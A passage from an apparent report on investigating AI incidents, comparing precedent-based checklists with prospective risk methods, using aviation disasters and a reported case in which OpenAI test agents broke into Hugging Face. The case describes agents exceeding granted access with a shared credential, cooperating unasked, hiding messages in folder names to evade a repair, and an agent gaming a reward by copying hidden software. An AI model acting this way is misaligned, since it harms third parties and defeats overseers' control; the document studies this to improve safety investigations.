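Five groups would need about 450 attempts in total, or more if steps from the same incident tend to be found or missed together. AI analysts could make the attempts cheaply, but people would have to repeat at least some of them to show whether the same method works best for both AI analysts and people. If two teams examined each report, the experimenters could also compare the capture-recapture estimate with the actual number of steps that both teams missed.

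## Whether precedent and existing models reach new kinds of failure

A checklist drawn from past disasters covers only steps that someone has seen before, and a fault tree contains only what its builder knew. Sceptics conclude that both will fail when an AI system does something new. Supporters of precedent reply that a new kind of accident usually has some familiar parts, such as a warning that nobody acted on, and that investigators with a good list will at least find those.

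### Accidents that prove the engineers wrong

Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, gives the sceptics a general argument. He calls an accident "epistemic" if it happens because a technical belief turns out to be false, even though engineers had good reasons to hold it. No test can reproduce the whole world, so engineers have to decide which conditions matter, and they base that decision on the theories they used in the design. A false theory can therefore produce both a flawed design and a test that the design passes.

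His main case is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. On 28 April 1988, a Boeing 737 was flying at 24,000 feet between two Hawaiian islands when 18 feet of its upper fuselage tore away. The escaping air swept a flight attendant to her death. The pilots landed on Maui, and everyone else survived.

Boeing had designed the fuselage to prevent this. Straps divided the metal skin into panels ten inches square. A crack that reached a strap was meant to turn, so that the skin would flap open around one panel and let the air out safely. The design allowed for tears of up to 40 inches, because Boeing expected the worst damage to come from a broken engine blade. When its engineers drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section, the skin flapped open as planned. They also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage section 150,000 times, twice the design life, and found no major cracks.

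Flight 243 failed in a way that neither test covered. Tiny cracks had formed around neighbouring rivet holes. Engineers knew about such cracks but believed that none could grow to 40 inches between inspections. But a row of them suddenly joined into one crack that was too long for the straps to stop. According to *Demonstrating damage tolerance of composite airframes*, a paper in NASA's archive, the original design did not account for this type of damage.

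Boeing's test section was new, properly bonded and in a dry laboratory. The Aloha aircraft was built in 1969 and flew short trips through salty air. Its layers of skin were poorly bonded, so salt water had seeped between them, corroded the metal and put extra stress on the rivets.

A fault tree based on the engineering of the time would have had no branch for cracks that join up. A checklist might have included metal fatigue, which had destroyed two de Havilland Comet airliners in 1954, but it would not have included the possibility that fatigue cracks could join up and make the straps ineffective.

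### The official explanation of the Aloha accident

The official finding reads more like a list of familiar mistakes. NTSB's *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711* gives the probable cause as the failure of the airline's maintenance programme to detect the damage. *B732, en-route, Maui Hawaii, 1988*, a summary of the case, quotes the agency's view that Aloha "had sufficient information regarding lap joint problems", meaning problems where the sheets of skin overlap. According to FAA's *Boeing 737-200*, a passenger noticed a crack as she boarded but did not tell the crew. Past accidents would have prompted an investigator to look for both a missed inspection and an unreported warning.

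The two explanations are compatible. Poor maintenance explains why the cracks were still there, and the false belief explains why they opened the cabin instead of a single panel. A report that covered only the maintenance would have missed the second step, and other airlines would have kept trusting the straps.

Downer accepts that people can interpret the case differently, and he does not rest his argument on it. He argues that if false beliefs cause some accidents, and even the best-founded beliefs are uncertain, then some epistemic accidents must occur. This shows that such accidents exist but not that they are common, and he thinks most accidents may have other causes.

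His argument is also mainly about foresight. The NTSB's investigators had no precedent for the joined cracks, but they had the aircraft, and they explained the failure within about a year. The first Comet lost in 1954 fell into the sea, and investigators could not find the cause before a second Comet failed the same way. These cases suggest that investigators can discover a new kind of causal step if the evidence survives, but depend more on precedent when it does not.

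Epistemic accidents also make useful precedents, because a false belief keeps causing accidents until someone corrects it. The exact combination of events at Three Mile Island, by contrast, may never recur. *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (Downer, 2019) attributes much of aviation's safety to this kind of correction. Engineers learned from tens of millions of flights and kept to very similar designs so that the lessons stayed relevant. Downer has also argued that the industry's way of managing reliability is highly specific to aviation. AI developers lack both the long history and the stable designs.

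### Few incidents, selectively reported

A small collection of incidents will miss many kinds of step by chance. Suppose that one kind of step occurs in 5 per cent of incidents. The chance that it appears in none of 20 recorded incidents is:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

A list-maker would need 59 incidents for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

The list-maker can use a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed to estimate the chance that the next step will be of a kind not yet on the list. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of steps recorded. If the 20 incidents contain 60 steps, and 12 kinds of step appear only once, the estimate is 12/60, or 20 per cent.

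Both calculations assume that the recorded incidents are a random sample. Jackson and colleagues report concerns that developers publicise good results and leave out failures, and that records often show that an incident occurred without describing what the AI system did. Some steps also make an incident harder to discover. Suppose that agents conceal their actions in 10 per cent of incidents, and that one in ten of those incidents becomes public, compared with half of the others. The share of public incidents that involve concealment is then:

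(0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50) ≈ 0.02

Concealment would be about five times rarer in the public record than in reality.

The record of AI incidents is growing. The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically. But it is hard to say how many separate cases these are. Sidhu and colleagues say it is still unsolved when one incident ends and whether a recurring failure counts once or many times. The 19 cases OpenAI had published by mid-October came from one company and mostly from two months, so several may share a cause.

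Systems also change between incidents. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks the infrastructure around it during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions used in ChatGPT. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they had longer to reason. Changes in set-up can therefore greatly alter an agent's behaviour even if the model stays the same, and companies also replace their models frequently.

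### Categories that go out of date

Lists of causes become outdated as the technology they describe changes. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a taxonomy based on AI methods and designed before the transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. Most incidents would now fall under its "other" category. Adding new categories solves that problem but makes it harder to compare new incidents with old ones.

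Broader categories stay usable for longer but are less informative. The three questions in the MIT causal taxonomy still apply to the Hugging Face break-in, but the answers would leave out the message board and the failed repair.

If a database keeps the original accounts, a language model could cheaply sort them again under new categories. But people who wrote before a category existed often had no reason to record the relevant detail. For example, an account of an agent that ignored an instruction may not mention whether the scaffolding had summarised the agent's context. Jackson and colleagues describe a similar gap in cybersecurity, where the common databases of software flaws do not usually record an AI system's contribution, even when other sources confirm it.

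### NASA's comparison of aviation and rail

Supporters of precedent argue that lessons from a technology can remain useful after that technology is gone. In *Identifying Human Errors and Error Mechanisms from Accident Reports*, Irshad and Walsh (2024) tested whether such lessons also carry over from one field to another. They were concerned with new kinds of aviation, such as one person controlling several drones, for which there are few past accidents to study. The rail industry has more experience with automation because some trains already run without drivers.

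They collected US aviation reports on accidents since 2020, and rail reports from the United States and Europe. Removing records with no usable description of causes left 3,826 aviation records and 2,979 rail records. Software grouped the descriptions by meaning into 260 aviation themes and 208 rail themes. People then read the themes, picked out those about human error and searched the records for the conditions and mechanisms behind each one.

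The study found 14 human errors in aviation and nine in rail, with three common to both. Someone using the rail list as a checklist for aviation would have found only three of the 14 errors by name. Irshad and Walsh still concluded that most of the errors, conditions and mechanisms, except those specific to one field, could inform safety in the other if engineers used judgement in applying them.

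That conclusion comes from a qualitative assessment. It would be more convincing if designers had used the rail list and found aviation hazards they would otherwise have missed. The method also filters out rare events, because a theme had to appear in at least three records. That threshold makes sense for finding common errors, but it would exclude the first case of a new one.

Irshad and Walsh expect human errors to transfer because people think in broadly the same way in a cockpit and in a train cab. The same reasoning applies to the engineers and managers at an AI company, but not obviously to AI agents, whose errors may have different mechanisms.

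### Old and new steps in the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI supports both sides in its technical report. It calls the break-in the first known case of an "automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization", but adds that such groups "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions". The table sorts six of the steps by their closest precedent.

| Step | Closest precedent | Placement |
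|---|---|---|
| Many agents shared one credential | Computer break-ins that spread through shared passwords | Clear precedent |
| Staff looked into an alert and let the run continue | FirstEnergy's operators dismissed calls about the grid in 2003 | Clear precedent |
| The repair left other flaws and the messaging in place | FirstEnergy restarted a server but not its alarms | Clear precedent |
| OpenAI resumed the tests the next day | A second Comet was lost before anyone had explained the first crash | Clear precedent, but overlaps with the repair |
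| Agents pooled their efforts unasked | None in the older disasters | Little or none |
| Agents may have carried habits over from training | Operators at Three Mile Island followed their training into a mistake | Weak |

The shared credential is the easiest to match to a precedent. OpenAI issued it so that agents could install software, and the agents used it to write their first notes without exploiting any flaw. They later used it to obtain administrator control. OpenAI lists strong authentication and narrow permissions among the long-standing basics of security. But the precedent comes from computer break-ins. A checklist based only on reactors and power grids would give just a general reminder that safeguards can share a weakness.

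The alert of 27 June is more disputable because it came from a hacking test, in which agents are supposed to attack things. Downer argues that before an accident, a warning may look no different from the ordinary untidiness of a working system. On that view, the scan was a warning only in hindsight. However, the responders also knew about the message board and the way into the rest of the network, neither of which was part of the test. That makes the case more like that of the operators who had good information and did not act on it.

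The partial repair also differs from its precedent because the agents adapted to it. They found new flaws and began hiding messages in folder names instead of in files, whereas FirstEnergy's software did nothing comparable. Human intruders also adapt in this way, so the closer precedent is again in computer security. The restart would have done little harm after a complete repair, so counting it separately from the partial repair makes precedent look slightly better than it is.

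The agents' cooperation is the hardest step to match to a precedent, because failures of equipment such as pumps and transmission lines involve no similar behavior. OpenAI had given the agents separate tasks and intended to keep them apart. Wijk and colleagues found that some nevertheless took part in experiments that could make them fail their own task, to get information for the group.

This placement is also disputable. An investigator who asked what the supposedly isolated agents had in common would have identified Artifactory, and could have found the messages there. Precedent could therefore have led an investigator to the channel, but not to the agents' willingness to use it to help one another. The cooperation was also less new to OpenAI than to everyone else, because agents had been leaving each other notes since May. OpenAI believes the habit grew out of training with an official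 collaboration tool.

It is uncertain whether training contributed to the break-in. If it did, this step has only a weak precedent among older disasters but a clear one in AI research. Training also misled the operators at Three Mile Island, but their instructors had chosen the lesson that misled them, whereas nobody at OpenAI meant to teach agents to get around restrictions. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing it. The agent found a way to copy the hidden original and earned a reward for the result. AI researchers have known for about a decade that models find unintended ways to earn rewards.

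The four steps with clear precedents all concern what OpenAI's staff set up or decided, and the other two concern the agents. For this incident, at least, precedent would have been most useful for examining the company's conduct.

### Looking beyond past incidents

Prospective methods try to find harmful pathways before anything has gone wrong. In Wisakanto and colleagues' version of probabilistic risk assessment, assessors start from the features of an AI system and ask what each could lead to, alone or in combination, whether it works well or badly. Some of OpenAI's agents had learned to collaborate, and all could write files to a service they shared. From these two facts, an assessor could infer that the agents might use the service as a message board, even without a past example. But the assessor would need to know that agents could write to the service, Artifactory, which OpenAI had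 provided for installing software.

Wisakanto and colleagues also recommend leaving a margin in risk estimates for dangers that nobody has thought of. This margin can help a company decide whether to release a model, but it doesn't help an investigator identify the missing step.

The workshop paper that Jackson and colleagues published in September 2026 lists what such methods have yet to solve:

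- **Coverage.** Nobody has an objective standard for how many scenarios are enough, so many current estimates may be lower bounds on the risk.
- **Loss of control.** Assessors have no historical cases to work from, and no shared catalogue of steps like the one that cybersecurity specialists use for attacks.
- **Dependence.** Most models treat their inputs as independent, although an AI system that improves at one step of an attack tends to improve at others. Ten inputs have 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs that might be related.
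- **Change.** Most models describe one moment, while attackers and defenders keep adapting.
- **Validation.** The catastrophes that the models are meant to predict have not happened, and near misses are poorly documented.

Some researchers use language models in place of scarce experts. Jackson and colleagues point out that this is circular, because the estimates then come from the kind of system being assessed. Investigators who ask an AI assistant to suggest missing steps face a related problem, because the assistant's suggestions may draw heavily on incidents that people have already described.

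Jackson and colleagues suggest partial checks on a model, such as whether its results change sharply when one input changes. A more direct check is whether the model includes the steps that led to a well-documented incident. For example, anyone who built a risk model of AI agents before July 2026 could check whether it included a way for an impossible task to lead to a break-in at another company. One case would prove little about the model as a whole, but a collection of cases could show which kinds of steps these models tend to leave out.

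### A test with older disasters

Researchers could test precedent in a similar way. One team would write a checklist using only disasters from before 2020. Another would take well-documented incidents from 2026, such as the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's four cases, and list the causal steps that the first public accounts left out. Analysts would read those first accounts, half of the analysts with the checklist, and write down what they would investigate. The main score would be the share of omitted steps that those investigations would have uncovered.

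The researchers would have to fix the scoring rules in advance. In the table, a checklist based on industrial disasters gets credit for three of the six steps, and adding computer break-ins raises this to four. A lenient judge would give the expanded checklist all six by accepting "safeguards share a weakness" as a prompt for the message board and "training can mislead" as a prompt for the agents' habits. A stricter rule would count a question only if it named a record to check or a person to ask. The researchers should also count questions that lead nowhere, because an analyst could miss few steps simply by asking about everything.

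Analysts should not already know how the incidents turned out. Few specialists would qualify after months of publicity, but AI models trained on data from before the incidents could take their place. The sample would also have to be large enough. If analysts uncovered 60 per cent of 80 omitted steps, the margin of error would be:

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 80) ≈ 0.11

The true figure could then lie anywhere from about 49 to 71 per cent, even if every step counted as independent.

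Scoring the checklist separately on steps by people and steps by agents would be more useful than giving a single total. If it found most of the people's steps but few of the agents', investigators could rely on it when they interview staff and spend more of their time reading transcripts. The researchers could then add the 2026 incidents to the checklist and test it on those from 2027. A much better score on the agents' steps would suggest that the checklist had missed them before only because there were too few past incidents to draw on. If the score stayed low, agents would probably be changing faster than anyone could update the checklist.
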